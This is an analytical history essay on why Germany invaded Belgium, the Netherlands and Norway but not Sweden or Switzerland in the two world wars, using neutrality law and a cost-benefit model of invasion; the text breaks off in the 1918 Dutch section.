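# Why some neutral states were invaded and others spared in the world wars

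## What neutrality promised and what an invader had to weigh

A neutral state takes no part in a war between others and claims the legal protection that comes with staying out. Many European states took that position in the First World War (1914–1918) and again in the Second (1939–1945). Among them, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland either bordered Germany or lay a short distance from it across the sea. All five were neutral when each war began, which gives ten outcomes to explain.

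| Country | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | German invasion, August 1914 | German invasion, May 1940 |
| Netherlands | No invasion | German invasion, May 1940 |
| Norway | No invasion | German invasion, April 1940 |
| Sweden | No invasion | No invasion |
| Switzerland | No invasion | No invasion |

Location alone cannot explain why some neutral states were invaded and others spared, although it seems to fit the cases of Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany left the Netherlands and Norway alone in the first war but conquered both in 1940, when they had the same coasts as in 1914 and much the same legal protection. At least part of the explanation must therefore lie in things that changed between the wars.

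### The rules of 1907

Delegates to a peace conference at The Hague wrote the rules of neutrality into two treaties on 18 October 1907. The treaty for land war, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), opens with the rule that neutral territory is inviolable. Belligerents (the states fighting the war) may not move troops, munitions or supply convoys across it. The neutral state must prevent such passage and intern any foreign troops it receives on its soil. If it uses force to keep an army out, that does not count as a hostile act.

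The same treaty left trade almost free. A neutral need not stop the export of arms or anything else an army can use, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both belligerents. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) forbids neutral governments themselves to supply warships, ammunition or other war material. A mining company could therefore sell ore to one side throughout a war without putting its country in breach.

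The naval rules were looser than the land rules, and the difference later mattered on Norway's coast. An army that crossed neutral territory broke the law, as did the neutral that let it through, but a warship could pass through neutral waters without affecting the country's neutrality. The ship could not fight there or use the ports as a base, and it could normally stay no more than 24 hours. The neutral had to watch for violations only as far as "the means at its disposal" allowed.

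Every right of a neutral state came with a duty, and a weak state could fail in that duty without meaning to. The historian Samuël Kruizinga notes in *Neutrality* (2016), an entry in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, that nobody had settled how much a neutral had to police its border. A belligerent looking for a reason to invade could always argue that the neutral was letting the enemy through.

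Both treaties also apply only if every belligerent has joined them, and Great Britain and Italy ratified neither, according to the comment published with the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) in the online archive Refworld. On a strict reading, then, neither treaty bound anyone once Britain was at war. This mattered less in practice, because the treaties largely restated existing law and governments continued to rely on them. *Foreign Policy (The Netherlands)* (Abbenhuis, 2017) describes how the Dutch did so throughout the First World War.

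Some neutrals had a treaty of their own in addition to these general rules. Lottaz (2025), in *Third-Party Actor Models*, distinguishes occasional neutrality, which a state adopts for a particular war, from permanent neutrality, a promise to stay out of all future wars as well. Switzerland's permanent neutrality dates from a multilateral treaty at the Congress of Vienna in 1815, and Belgium entered the First World War with a permanent neutrality that the great powers had guaranteed in 1839. Dutch neutrality was a policy that successive governments chose to continue, and no foreign power had imposed or guaranteed it, as 1914-1918-online's *The Netherlands* (2014) explains. In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium despite its guarantee and went around the Netherlands, which had none.

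There was no international police force to enforce these promises. The Permanent Court of Arbitration could hear a dispute only if both governments agreed to bring it. The International Prize Court, which the 1907 Hague conference planned for cases about captured ships, never opened. A guarantor might go to war for a neutral, but it would decide that for itself at the time.

Neutral states could sometimes get compensation under the law after an attack. Golson (2011), in *The Economics of Neutrality*, gives two examples. Japan paid the United States about $2.2 million for bombing the USS Panay on a Chinese river in 1937, when the United States was neutral, and the United States paid Switzerland $4 million after American aircraft bombed the town of Schaffhausen in 1944. In both cases the government that paid wanted to stay on good terms with the country it had hit, a motive that a government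 set on conquest does not have.

Neutrality law had influenced the great powers in the nineteenth century. According to Kruizinga, they valued neutrality because it kept wars small and protected trade between European states and their overseas markets, so they had reasons to respect it even when a particular neutral was in the way. This changed in 1914, when both blocs came to see the war as a fight to remake the world. From then on, a country's neutrality had to be of practical use to the belligerents.

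### Two peaceful relations, both under pressure

Lottaz describes neutrality as a triangle, in which the neutral state is at peace with each of two belligerents that are at war with each other. He thinks the common picture of a neutral standing in the middle between two enemies is misleading. Neutrality is the state's attitude towards the war between the other two, and that war puts it in the position of a neutral whether or not it wants to be there. Lottaz illustrates this with a man on the far side of the moon who has never heard of Earth. The man takes no side in any earthly war, but it would be odd to call him neutral, because he has no relation with anyone who is fighting, whereas a government that knows about the war and trades with the belligerents does.

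The triangle's two peaceful sides, A's relations with B1 and with B2, matter most here because each belligerent cares about what A does for the other. B1 presses A to sell less to B2 or to guard a border more closely, and B2 makes the same demands about B1. A concession that improves A's relations with one can damage its relations with the other. Abbenhuis describes Dutch foreign policy in the First World War as respect for the law combined with careful management of relations with each belligerent.

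The triangle also helps explain a case that looks strange if neutrality means impartial goodwill. Japan and the Soviet Union signed a neutrality pact in April 1941 and kept it for more than four years while each fought the other's allies. They distrusted each other throughout, but the pact held because it suited both. It ended when the Soviet Union denounced it and declared war in August 1945.

### The terms of the decision

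Four factors recur in explanations of why a belligerent did or did not invade a neutral: the neutral's location, its resources, the effort and losses an invasion would involve, and its usefulness as a neutral.

Location can matter in two ways. Positional value (V) is what a belligerent gains only by holding the territory, such as a route around the enemy's fortifications, a port or an airfield. Denial value (D) is the loss it avoids by keeping its enemy from taking the territory first. A stretch of coast may be of little use to a belligerent but still be a serious danger in enemy hands. Denial value only matters if the enemy might come, so it has to be multiplied by p, the chance that the belligerent gives to the enemy moving in first. The belligerent bases this estimate on intelligence reports and guesswork, and it can be badly wrong.

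Resources don't need their own variable because the others already account for them. If a country sells its ore freely, a buyer gains little by seizing the mine. If it refuses to sell, a belligerent can get the ore only by conquest, so the ore counts toward V. If the enemy might capture the mine, the ore raises D.

The cost of invasion (C) covers the forces, time and losses needed to conquer and hold a country. The size of the defending army is a poor guide to C. Belgium had 600,000 men under arms, Switzerland 435,000, Sweden 403,000, the Netherlands 400,000 and Norway 56,000, according to Golson's figures, which date from between 1937 and 1940. Belgium had ten tanks and the other four had none, against Germany's 4,700. Germany invaded Belgium even though it had the largest of the five armies, and invaded the Netherlands but not Sweden, though their armies were almost the same size. Terrain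 and distance must matter a good deal, and so must whatever else the invader needs its troops for at the time.

Usefulness as a neutral (L) is what a belligerent gets from a country only while it stays neutral: goods, transit, finance and diplomatic services. Scholars disagree about how large L can be. The economist Mancur Olson argued that no single good is decisive in wartime, because a belligerent can find substitutes for whatever it lacks. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Golson answers that the substitutes for neutral goods were often more expensive or worse, and that some services, such as Swiss diplomatic representation between enemies, had no easy replacement. If Olson is right, trade did little to keep the neutrals safe, though Golson's examples suggest it could help.

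Another term, R, is the harm to the invader from other states' reactions, since an invasion may bring a new enemy into the war or turn other neutrals hostile. Law affects the invader's decision through R, because even a guarantee that no court will enforce raises R if other states are prepared to act on it.

A belligerent that weighed all this would invade if

V + pD > C + L + R

This extends a game in Golson's thesis, in which a belligerent invades if X, its net benefit from war, is larger than Z, the concessions the neutral offers. X corresponds roughly to V minus C, and Z to L. The neutral will concede no more than Y, the harm an invasion would do to it, so peace requires X < Z < Y. If the invader would gain more than the neutral would lose, no concessions would be acceptable to both. Golson doubts that Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands or Norway could have offered Germany enough to prevent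 invasion in 1940, because taking them brought such large strategic gains and required so few military resources.

When there are two belligerents, Golson adds a term A for the value of the neutral's trade to the enemy, and the condition becomes X + A < Z < Y. A neutral that serves both sides well may therefore be less safe than its exports to either one would suggest. The same effect lowers L in the longer inequality, because L must be net of the harm that the neutral's sales to the enemy do.

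As an invented example, let V = 30, D = 100, C = 40, L = 40 and R = 10, so that the right-hand side is 90. If the belligerent is sure that its enemy will stay out, p is zero, the left-hand side is only 30, and invasion is a clear mistake. More generally, the condition is 30 + 100p > 90, which holds only if p exceeds 0.6. A report that raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore enough to reverse the decision, even if nothing about the country itself changes.

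(D has to include the trade that would stop if the enemy got there first, here 40 of the 100. Otherwise the sum would charge the invader for losing goods that it was about to lose anyway.)

The other terms can also determine whether invasion is worthwhile. If C rises from 40 to 70, the threshold for p rises to 0.9. If C rises to 85, invasion is not worthwhile even if the enemy is certain to come. If instead V rises from 30 to 95, invasion is worthwhile even if there is no chance that the enemy will come (p = 0).

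Nobody did this calculation in 1914 or 1940. The inequality is a way to organize the evidence, and its weakness is that six quantities can be made to fit any outcome after the event. Golson's game has the same weakness. Golson treats the survival of Spain, Sweden and Switzerland as clear cases of Z exceeding X without giving a figure for X, so every neutral that survived would confirm the model. The inequality is useful only when there is evidence for its terms from before the decision, such as war plans, orders and minutes of meetings.

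### Why neither side could leave the territory alone

Suppose both belligerents face those same numbers (V = 30, D = 100 and so on). If both stay out, each keeps its trade with the neutral, worth 40. If one invades, it ends up with 30 − 40 − 10 = −20. The other loses its trade and faces an enemy in a better position, which leaves it at −60. Even the invader is therefore 60 worse off than if both had stayed out. Each may still try to invade first, because −20 is better than the −60 it would get if the other did.

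This is a commitment problem, in which both rivals would prefer to leave the territory alone but neither can trust the other to do so. In the standard treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. Both would therefore do better by agreeing not to fight, but neither can make a believable promise to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings do not help, because one misplaced act of trust could be fatal.

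Fearon raises a serious objection. In the numerical example, each side would rather stay out than cheat if it knew that the other would stay out. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Fearon finds it farfetched that a small number of states would fail at it if coordination were the only difficulty, because they could talk to each other.

I think the objection is right about the example and wrong about the wars, for two reasons.

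The first reason is that neither belligerent can see the other's numbers. One with V at 95 intends to invade whatever happens, but it will promise restraint just as warmly as one with V at 30. Fearon shows that a statement anyone can make without penalty carries no information here, because everyone would make whichever statement worked best. He treats this as a problem of information, separate from commitment. The second reason is a problem of commitment. The payoffs keep changing during a war. An ally collapses or a new front opens, and by spring a government may gain from breaking a promise it made sincerely in the autumn, and nobody can enforce that promise.

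Speed makes this worse, because whoever reaches a neutral's harbours and airfields first can defend them against a rival who then has to attack. In Fearon's model, a peaceful deal can hold only if striking first improves a state's odds by less than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to rule out every deal, even in July 1914. More plausibly, it leaves fewer deals that could hold, which makes other problems more likely to end in war.

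Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, applies the argument to buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength from it, and neither can credibly commit to sparing it. Fazal finds that buffer states are significantly more likely than other states to die. Golson, using Norway as an example, compares the situation to a bank run. Once one belligerent has good reason to invade, the neutral's concessions no longer restrain the other, and it is in everyone's interest to rush in.

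A neutral could try to avoid invasion by handing over the land a belligerent wanted. Finland faced that choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon counts this as a commitment problem too, since the Soviet Union had no way to bind itself to stop at the islands.

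*Small States in Great Power Politics* takes a less bleak view of buffers, arguing that a state between two rivals can soften their rivalry and has several strategies for staying independent. Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers*, model a passive state between two aggressive ones and work out when it acts as a buffer. A neutral can survive even where D in the inequality is high if it persuades each side that the other will not invade.

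In the spring of 1916 the Dutch had to show Germany that they would defend their coast against Britain. On 29 March the German foreign minister told the Dutch envoy in Berlin that information pointed to an imminent British attack on the south-western province of Zeeland, and that Germany would do whatever it thought necessary. The Dutch government had no evidence of any British plan, but it cancelled all military leave, which enlarged the army by a tenth overnight, and told Britain and its allies that it was tightening its defences against them. The next day Germany reported that its intelligence had been false. According to 1914-1918-online, the Germans had wanted proof that the Dutch would act if their coast seemed to be under threat, and they had got it.

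## Belgium, invaded in 1914 and again in 1940

After losing the war of 1870–1871 to Prussia and its German allies, France fortified its new eastern border. Large fortresses at Belfort, Epinal, Toul and Verdun, with smaller forts in some of the gaps, blocked most of the ground between Switzerland and Luxembourg. The defences along the Belgian border further north were thin, so the easiest way for a German army to reach Paris was through Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had promised to respect.

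Article 7 of the *Treaty of London* of April 1839 required Belgium to be an independent and "perpetually Neutral State" and to observe neutrality towards all other states. Britain, Austria, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the arrangement.

The guarantee held in 1870, when Belgium's neighbours Prussia and France fought each other but kept their armies out of Belgium. A few weeks into that war, Britain and Prussia signed a further agreement to reaffirm Belgian neutrality, published in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*. Britain signed a matching treaty with France, also printed in The Gazette, which commits Britain to defend Belgium but not to join the wider war.

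In 1870, the Prussians also had little reason to enter Belgium. Lukas Grawe notes in *An Unimportant Obstacle?* (2021) that the French border was still completely unfortified, so the general staff did not need a detour. Even in 1888, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck asked whether a march through Belgium might be expedient, the army's deputy chief of staff said no. He thought it better to let the French violate Belgian neutrality and take the blame.

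The staff's position changed under Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief from 1891 to 1905. Germany now expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and Schlieffen wanted to destroy the French army before the slower Russians could invade East Prussia. His intelligence officers told him that the fortress line could not be taken quickly. In 1898 he compared the two routes around it. The southern route led through Switzerland, where the Germans would have to beat an army ready for war and then force the fortified passes of the Jura mountains. The northern route led through Luxembourg, which had no army, and Belgium, whose weak army would probably withdraw into its forts.

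Belgium was also easy to cross. According to Grawe, the Germans knew that it had 10,000 kilometres of roads, 4,700 kilometres of railway (the densest network in western Europe) and nine major routes linking Germany with France. Schlieffen expected its rich farmland to help feed his troops. Much of what made Belgium attractive for trade also helped an invading army, and so raised its positional value.

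### Schlieffen's memorandum

*The Schlieffen Plan* (Schlieffen, 1905) compared France to a single large fortress. The wall between Belfort and Verdun was almost impossible to take, but the stretch from Mézières to Dunkirk, along the Belgian border, had gaps and hardly any troops. Schlieffen proposed to assemble 23 army corps and twelve and a half reserve corps between Metz and Wesel and wheel them to the left, with the greatest weight on the right wing. A much smaller force would stay near the Moselle and attack Nancy to hold as many French troops there as possible.

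The route crossed three neutral states, and he expected a different response from each. Luxembourg would only protest. The Dutch, he thought, would see a Britain allied with France as at least as much an enemy as Germany, so a treaty with them was possible. Belgium would probably resist, and its army would withdraw to the fortress of Antwerp. He assigned five reserve corps to surround it there, about one in seven of the corps in the main movement, and doubted that even these would be enough. A few brigades of older reservists would be enough to watch Liège and Namur. He also hoped that Belgium, under enough pressure, might hand over its fortresses to stay out of the fight.

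Schlieffen said almost nothing about Britain, the country most likely to go to war over Belgium, except that if British troops landed on the Channel coast, the Germans would stop, defeat them and carry on.

Historians dispute whether the Schlieffen Plan was ever Germany's war plan. Terence Zuber, a historian and retired US Army officer, began the argument in 1999 and sums it up in *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, by which time it had run to sixteen journal articles. He points out that the plan needed 96 divisions when Germany had 72, and that it dealt with a war against France alone. In his view, Schlieffen wrote it in early 1906, just after retiring, to argue for a bigger army. Schlieffen's last war game, in November and December 1905, had the Germans on the defensive on both fronts. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley, Annika Mombauer and Gerhard Gross all replied to Zuber, Gross under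 the title "There Was a Schlieffen Plan".

The missing divisions are weaker evidence than they look, because the general staff sometimes planned with units that existed only on paper, according to 1914-1918-online's entry on Schlieffen's successor, *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016). But Zuber is right that the memorandum and the campaign of 1914 differ in important ways. University of Liège's *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014) describes research by the historian Christophe Bechet, who finds that Schlieffen's earlier plans sent at most one or two armies into the Belgian Ardennes, the wooded hills of the south-east. Only the last plan sent five of the eight armies through Belgium.

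The dispute matters more for Schlieffen's reputation than for explaining the invasion of Belgium. By 1897 he had written that Germany should be willing to violate Belgian neutrality in an offensive against France, and in 1914 the German army followed a plan by Helmuth von Moltke, who had succeeded him in 1906.

Moltke changed Germany's war plan to leave the Netherlands alone, so the whole right wing had to squeeze past Liège, just south of the Dutch border. To keep to the timetable, he planned to seize the city by surprise, before the Belgians could fill the gaps between its forts and before his own army had finished mobilising. Germany would therefore have to attack Belgium in the first days of a war, whatever France or Britain was doing. Grawe adds that the general staff did not tell the politicians about the raid.

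### Was Germany afraid that France would go first?

Schlieffen and Moltke both gave the fear of a French advance through Belgium as a reason for invading it. As early as 1892 Schlieffen argued against strengthening German fortifications in Alsace-Lorraine, because this might lead the French to go through Belgium instead. In a draft of his 1905 memorandum he called it self-defence not to rely on Belgian neutrality. The German general staff kept a dossier on the danger. The fear had some basis. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, considered marching through Belgium, but his government forbade it.

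The evidence from before 1914 points to the fortress line as the main reason. In 1909 Moltke sent the officer in charge of watching France to see whether an army could break through it. The officer reported that the attackers would be stuck in front of the forts for a long time while the Russians invaded East Prussia. In 1913 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, asked Moltke to reconsider invading Belgium. Moltke briefly considered attacking Russia first, and that winter he played through a campaign against France that respected Belgian neutrality, but the results did not satisfy him. If the danger of a French march through Belgium had been decisive, a French promise to stay out would have mattered to him, and there is no sign that it did.

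Moltke judged V large enough to justify invasion even if p was zero, so Belgium could not have saved itself by persuading Germany that France would stay away.

### The decision of August 1914

German troops entered Luxembourg on Sunday 2 August. The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* says the Germans treated Belgium "with slightly more ceremony". That evening the German envoy in Brussels demanded free passage and gave the government twelve hours to answer.

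In the demand reprinted in *German Request for and Belgian Denial of Free Passage through Belgium* (2015), Germany claimed to have "reliable information" that French forces meant to march along the Meuse. It argued that Belgium could not stop them alone, so Germany had to act first. If the Belgians stayed friendly, Germany would guarantee their independence and possessions when peace was made, leave the country, buy supplies for cash and pay for any damage. If they resisted, or blew up railways and tunnels, Germany would treat them as an enemy and leave the future of the two states to "the decision of arms".

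At a meeting in September 1911, the Belgian foreign minister and his staff predicted that Germany would ask for passage and took it as obvious that Belgium would refuse (Bechet, *Pre-war Military Planning (Belgium)*, 1914-1918-online, 2014). Belgium refused on the morning of 3 August 1914. In its reply, it cited France's formal assurance of 1 August and said it would fight a French invader just as hard.

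Belgium's reply stressed honour, but the German offer was also a poor one. By letting the Germans through, Belgium would have failed in its duty as a neutral and given France a reason to treat it as hostile. In return, Germany would have guaranteed Belgium's independence, which it had already done. Germany could not make a new guarantee believable when it was about to break the existing one. The Finns faced the same commitment problem in 1939 when they refused to give up their islands.

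The invasion began on 4 August. That day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that "necessity knows no law". According to the text The Spectator (1914) reprinted from *The Times*, he admitted that the invasion broke international law and promised to make good "the wrong" once Germany had reached its military goal. He acknowledged that France had undertaken to respect Belgian neutrality as long as Germany did, but said that Germany, unlike France, could not wait. This argument was much closer to the general staff's real reasoning than anything in the note of 2 August.

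That same day, Britain demanded that Germany withdraw, and it went to war when the deadline passed. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, justified the decision to the American ambassador by arguing that if Germany acquired Belgium, it would go on to acquire the Netherlands and then Denmark (Page (1914), in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*). The treaty gave Britain its legal ground, but Grey was also describing denial value, the danger to Britain of a coast in German hands. Britain did not go to war over Luxembourg, although the powers had guaranteed it too, in 1867.

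Liège held out longer than Moltke had hoped. The Germans got into the city within days, but needed very heavy howitzers to break the ring of forts, the last of which fell in mid-August. It is uncertain how long this delayed them. Bechet puts the delay at one or two days. *August 15, 1914*, part of a day-by-day account of the campaign, collects estimates from no delay to a week and argues for three days, because the army on the far right set off on 13 August instead of the 10th. On most of these estimates, the delay was short for a campaign planned to last weeks. *Germany's Renewed Request for Free Passage through Belgium* records that the Germans repeated their request after Liège fell and that Belgium refused again.

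Between August and October 1914 the German army deliberately killed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France, according to 1914-1918-online's *Atrocities* (2017). At Dinant, on the Meuse, soldiers killed 674 people, a tenth of the town's population. The soldiers often believed that civilians had shot at them, but the shots had almost always come from French or Belgian troops under cover. In late 1916 the Germans deported more than 58,000 Belgians to work in Germany and forced another 62,000 to work behind the front. At least 2,614 of these labourers died.

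### What the breach cost Germany

The worst consequence for Germany was British entry into the war. In a memorandum of early 1913, Moltke wrote that marching through Belgium would add the British army to Germany's enemies, but he still thought British neutrality was not worth giving up the march. After the raid on Liège ran into trouble, Kaiser Wilhelm II complained that the attack on Belgium had brought him war with England, according to Moltke's memoirs as reported in The Spectator (1923). Moltke claimed in the memoirs that he had always foreseen this, and the 1913 memorandum supports his claim.

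He had foreseen that Britain would fight, but he underestimated how much this would matter. In August 1914 Britain sent four infantry divisions and some cavalry to France, a force that a German planner could reasonably discount if the campaign would last only six weeks. By 1918 Britain had well over a million men on the Western Front, and its navy had been blockading Germany for four years. The harm from other states' reactions (R), which would have been small in a short war, became enormous as the war went on.

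Moltke was inconsistent about how long a war he expected. He spared the Dutch because Germany would need their ports if the British navy blockaded its own. This was a precaution against a long war with Britain, but the main justification for the route he chose was that the war would be short.

It is hard to say how much the invasion of Belgium by itself harmed Germany. The British cabinet was divided until the last days before the war, and several ministers who opposed fighting for France accepted fighting for Belgium. Britain might have come in later anyway to prevent a French defeat. But it would probably have been slower and less united, and Moltke's schedule was so tight that even a few weeks could have made a difference. Bechet thinks Belgian resistance had little military effect but did more than any diplomatic argument could to convince the French and British publics of German guilt.

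### The same route in 1940

Belgium gave up neutrality after the First World War and signed a military agreement with France in 1920. It moved back towards neutrality in 1936, after German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland and France did nothing to stop them. King Leopold III told his ministers that October that Belgium should keep out of its neighbours' quarrels, and Britain and France released it from its obligations to them the following spring. On 13 October 1937 Germany promised to respect Belgian territory unless Belgium joined in military action against it. In October 1939 Hitler issued a directive ordering an offensive through Belgium.

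By 1940 France had built stronger fortifications, the Maginot Line, along the German border, but the main works again ended short of the Belgian frontier. The reaction of other states mattered much less than in 1914, since Britain and France were already at war with Germany and an attack on Belgium would bring in no other great power. Bethmann Hollweg had apologised for violating Belgian neutrality in 1914, but in November 1939 Hitler told his commanders that breaking Belgian and Dutch neutrality was of no importance, because nobody would ask about it after a German victory.

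The first German plan put the main thrust through northern Belgium. On 10 January 1940 a German light aircraft lost its way, crossed the Meuse and came down near the small Belgian town of Mechelen. Major Hellmuth Reinberger, who was on board, tried to burn the plans he was carrying. The Belgians recovered most of them and soon established that they were genuine, according to HistoryNet, a history magazine site.

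Belgium now had strong evidence that Germany meant to attack, and the French and British wanted permission to move in and meet the attack on prepared ground. Letting them in would end Belgium's neutrality and give Germany an excuse to invade, but if Belgium kept them out, they would arrive late. The government refused them entry and strengthened its own defences, so the Allies had to wait at the border until the Germans attacked.

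It is unclear how much the crash changed the German plan. According to the HistoryNet article, without it the Germans would almost certainly have carried out the old plan, run into the best Allied divisions and perhaps lost. Another HistoryNet article says Hitler scrapped the plan in a rage and demanded a new one. But General Erich von Manstein had been pressing for a different main thrust since the end of October, more than two months before the crash. He presented the idea to Hitler in person on 17 February, at a breakfast in Berlin that Melvin's *Manstein and Sichelschnitt* treats as a turning point in world history. The captured papers probably helped Manstein's case by discrediting the old plan.

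The new plan moved the main thrust south to the Ardennes, which lie mostly in Belgium and Luxembourg, so the tanks still had to cross both countries to reach the French border at Sedan. The Germans also kept a secondary attack on northern Belgium and the Netherlands, partly as a lure. They expected the best French and British troops to rush forward to the river Dyle, east of Brussels, as soon as Belgium called for help. The Allies did so, and the German tanks then drove to the Channel behind them. Under the old plan the Germans had needed Belgium as a route to France, and now they also needed it to draw the Allied troops forward. Its coast and airfields would still be useful against Britain.

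Luxembourg lost its independence on the same day, 10 May, when German troops overran its few hundred soldiers and gendarmes. In both wars it lay on Germany's invasion route and could not inflict serious losses on an invader.

### Would a stronger army have kept Belgium out?

Belgium's defeat in 1940 counts against the idea that a large army could protect a neutral state. Belgium had about 600,000 men under arms, roughly one in fourteen of its people, and it still fell in eighteen days. German glider troops landed on top of Eben-Emael, its most modern fort, on the first morning, and the garrison surrendered the next day. By the time the army capitulated on 28 May, the German breakthrough in France had cut it off together with the British and some of the best French divisions, so the capitulation does not prove that it fought badly. More men on the Belgian plain would not have stopped that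 breakthrough. A stronger force in the Ardennes might have slowed it, but Belgium had posted only light troops there, with orders to block the roads and withdraw.

The claim is stronger for 1914. The Belgian army had 234,000 men that August, half of them in fortresses and rear services. The field army had about a hundred machine guns, and the whole force had fewer than 5,000 officers. German staff officers had held a low opinion of it for years. In a 1908 memorandum, they rated it hardly equal to Germany's reserve divisions. In 1911 Moltke expected it to fall apart easily unless it retreated to Antwerp, though he thought far better of the Swiss. Bechet estimates that with earlier conscription Belgium could have mobilised 350,000 men, which would have made a German crossing more dangerous.

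A stronger army would have made Belgium harder to invade and deprived Germany of its best excuse for invading, because the German ultimatum rested on the claim that Belgium could not keep the French out by itself. Germany might have invaded anyway, but one of its secondary motives would have been weaker.

Belgium tried to strengthen its army, but the attempt may have made things worse. A law of August 1913 was meant to raise the army's wartime strength from 180,000 to 340,000 men. Grawe finds that it alarmed the German general staff without deterring them. They concluded that if they had to go through Belgium, they should do it before the reform took effect. In late July 1914, when German intelligence reported that the Belgians were mobilising and strengthening the defences of Liège, Moltke feared that his surprise attack would fail and pressed for war at once. Grawe calls this news decisive,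 which may be too strong, since Russia's mobilisation also gave Moltke an urgent reason for war.

This argument is about timing, and it does not show that a strong Belgian army would have been useless. Moltke told the chancellor in December 1912 that any change to the war plan might have to wait until Belgium had carried out its reform, because until then Belgium would be too weak to defend its neutrality. But the 1913 law would have reached full effect only in 1923. To be ready by 1914, Belgium would have had to pass a similar law around 1904, when its parliament was still arguing over an annual intake of 13,000 recruits.

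## The Netherlands, spared in 1914 and invaded in 1940

The Dutch province of Limburg extends south between Germany and Belgium and is only about five kilometres wide at one point. A German army heading for northern Belgium had to cross this strip or squeeze past its southern end. Schlieffen planned to cross it, but in August 1914 the Germans went around it. In May 1940 they crossed it and conquered the rest of the country. The Dutch had the same neighbour and the same policy of armed neutrality both times, so comparing the two decisions can help show what else had changed.

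### Moltke's windpipe

In 1907–1908 Moltke and his aide Erich Ludendorff commissioned a study of the Belgian and Dutch defences. According to *Bullying the Neutrals* (2013), the study found that the Dutch army was no match for the German one but could delay the march for a critical period. A hostile Dutch army would also have stood beside the German right wing, with harbours behind it where British troops could land. An invasion would therefore have taken time that Moltke could not spare and required troops to guard that flank.

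Moltke's other reason was economic. He was not sure of a quick victory over France, and he expected Britain to blockade the German coast. As long as the Netherlands stayed neutral, ships could unload at Rotterdam and barges could carry the goods up the Rhine to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. He wanted the country to serve as Germany's "windpipe", a word quoted in 1914-1918-online. If the Germans occupied it, the British navy could blockade the Dutch ports as well.

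Crossing Limburg would have given Moltke a wider route into Belgium, but he could reach Belgium without it. Dutch territory therefore had little positional value in 1914, and the Netherlands looked very useful as a neutral. Sparing it still meant that he had to use the narrower route past Liège.

After the war, Dutch officers argued that this detour had weakened the German advance enough to help cause the defeat on the Marne in September 1914, which ended the march on Paris. Klinkert (2019), in *‘In the interest of peace and quiet in Europe’*, a study of Dutch neutrality from 1890 to 1940, notes that they were answering French and Belgian officers who distrusted the Dutch defence of Limburg. The Dutch claim is hard to test because much else went wrong for the Germans on the Marne, including very poor communication between Moltke and his generals.

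### Serving both sides

Once the war had begun, Britain had to decide what to do about trade through Rotterdam, where Dutch merchants could legally import American grain or copper and sell it on to Germany. The Dutch government could not promise Britain to stop them without favouring one belligerent.

In November 1914 a group of Dutch bankers, shipowners and merchants got around this difficulty by founding a private company, the Netherlands Oversea Trust. Importers signed a contract with the Trust, promising that their goods would stay in the country, and put up a financial guarantee. The Trust then had the goods shipped in its own name, and the British navy let them through. If an importer broke the promise, the Trust could fine the importer and refuse to handle further shipments. Because the Trust was a private company, the Dutch government could tell Germany that it had not signed any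 agreement itself.

The contracts left a large gap, because a farmer could feed imported maize to pigs, as the contracts allowed, and then sell the pork to Germany. Britain responded from 1915 by pressing the Trust to accept quotas that limited many imports to roughly what the country had used before the war. In 1916 Britain also contracted to buy a share of Dutch farm exports, partly to keep the food out of Germany.

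Germany tolerated the Trust because Dutch farms needed overseas fodder and fertiliser to produce the food Germany was buying. Germany had its own leverage over the Dutch, who depended on German coal.

The windpipe therefore worked differently from how Moltke had imagined. Britain blocked most of the overseas goods, but Germany got Dutch cheese, butter, meat and vegetables. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, argues that the Dutch trade outlet helped Germany hold out for as long as it did. That is plausible, but the outlet was narrow, since German cities still went hungry from the winter of 1916–1917. Supplying both sides also caused considerable hardship for the Dutch. In July 1917 crowds in Amsterdam plundered potato stocks, angry that the country was still exporting food, and soldiers killed several of them.

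The belligerents also valued Dutch neutrality for military reasons. Klinkert points out that it covered Germany's north-western flank and made it easier for Britain to control the North Sea, and that both sides used the country as a base for spying. But Dutch neutrality also hindered both sides. Germany captured Antwerp in October 1914 but could not use it as a naval base, because the Scheldt, the port's outlet to the sea, runs through the Dutch province of Zeeland, and the Dutch had closed it to warships. Britain could not bomb the Ruhr while Dutch territory lay in between.

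Klinkert finds only two wartime plans for fighting on Dutch soil. Under Fall K, a German plan of 1916, troops would attack Zeeland from occupied Belgium while naval aircraft bombed Dutch bridges and railway yards to slow the Dutch army. The Germans would carry it out only if a British landing was imminent. Under Scheme S, Britain would send a brigade and some aircraft to Zeeland to help the Dutch against a German attack, but only if the Dutch cooperated.

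Each side was thus planning to deny Zeeland to the other, and neither meant to move first. Whether either invaded depended on p, the probability it assigned to the enemy invading. The Dutch worked to keep p low, as they had during the scare of spring 1916, and the Germans may have tried to help them. German agents revealed Fall K to Dutch intelligence, possibly to frighten the Dutch into strengthening Zeeland against Britain.

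### How neutrality nearly failed in 1918

By March 1918 both sides wanted things that the Dutch could hardly give without breaching their neutrality. The Allies were short of ships to carry American troops and equipment across the Atlantic, and wanted to use Dutch ones. Germany was sending sand and gravel through Dutch territory to Belgium, supposedly to repair roads, but was using some of it to build concrete pillboxes for its trenches.

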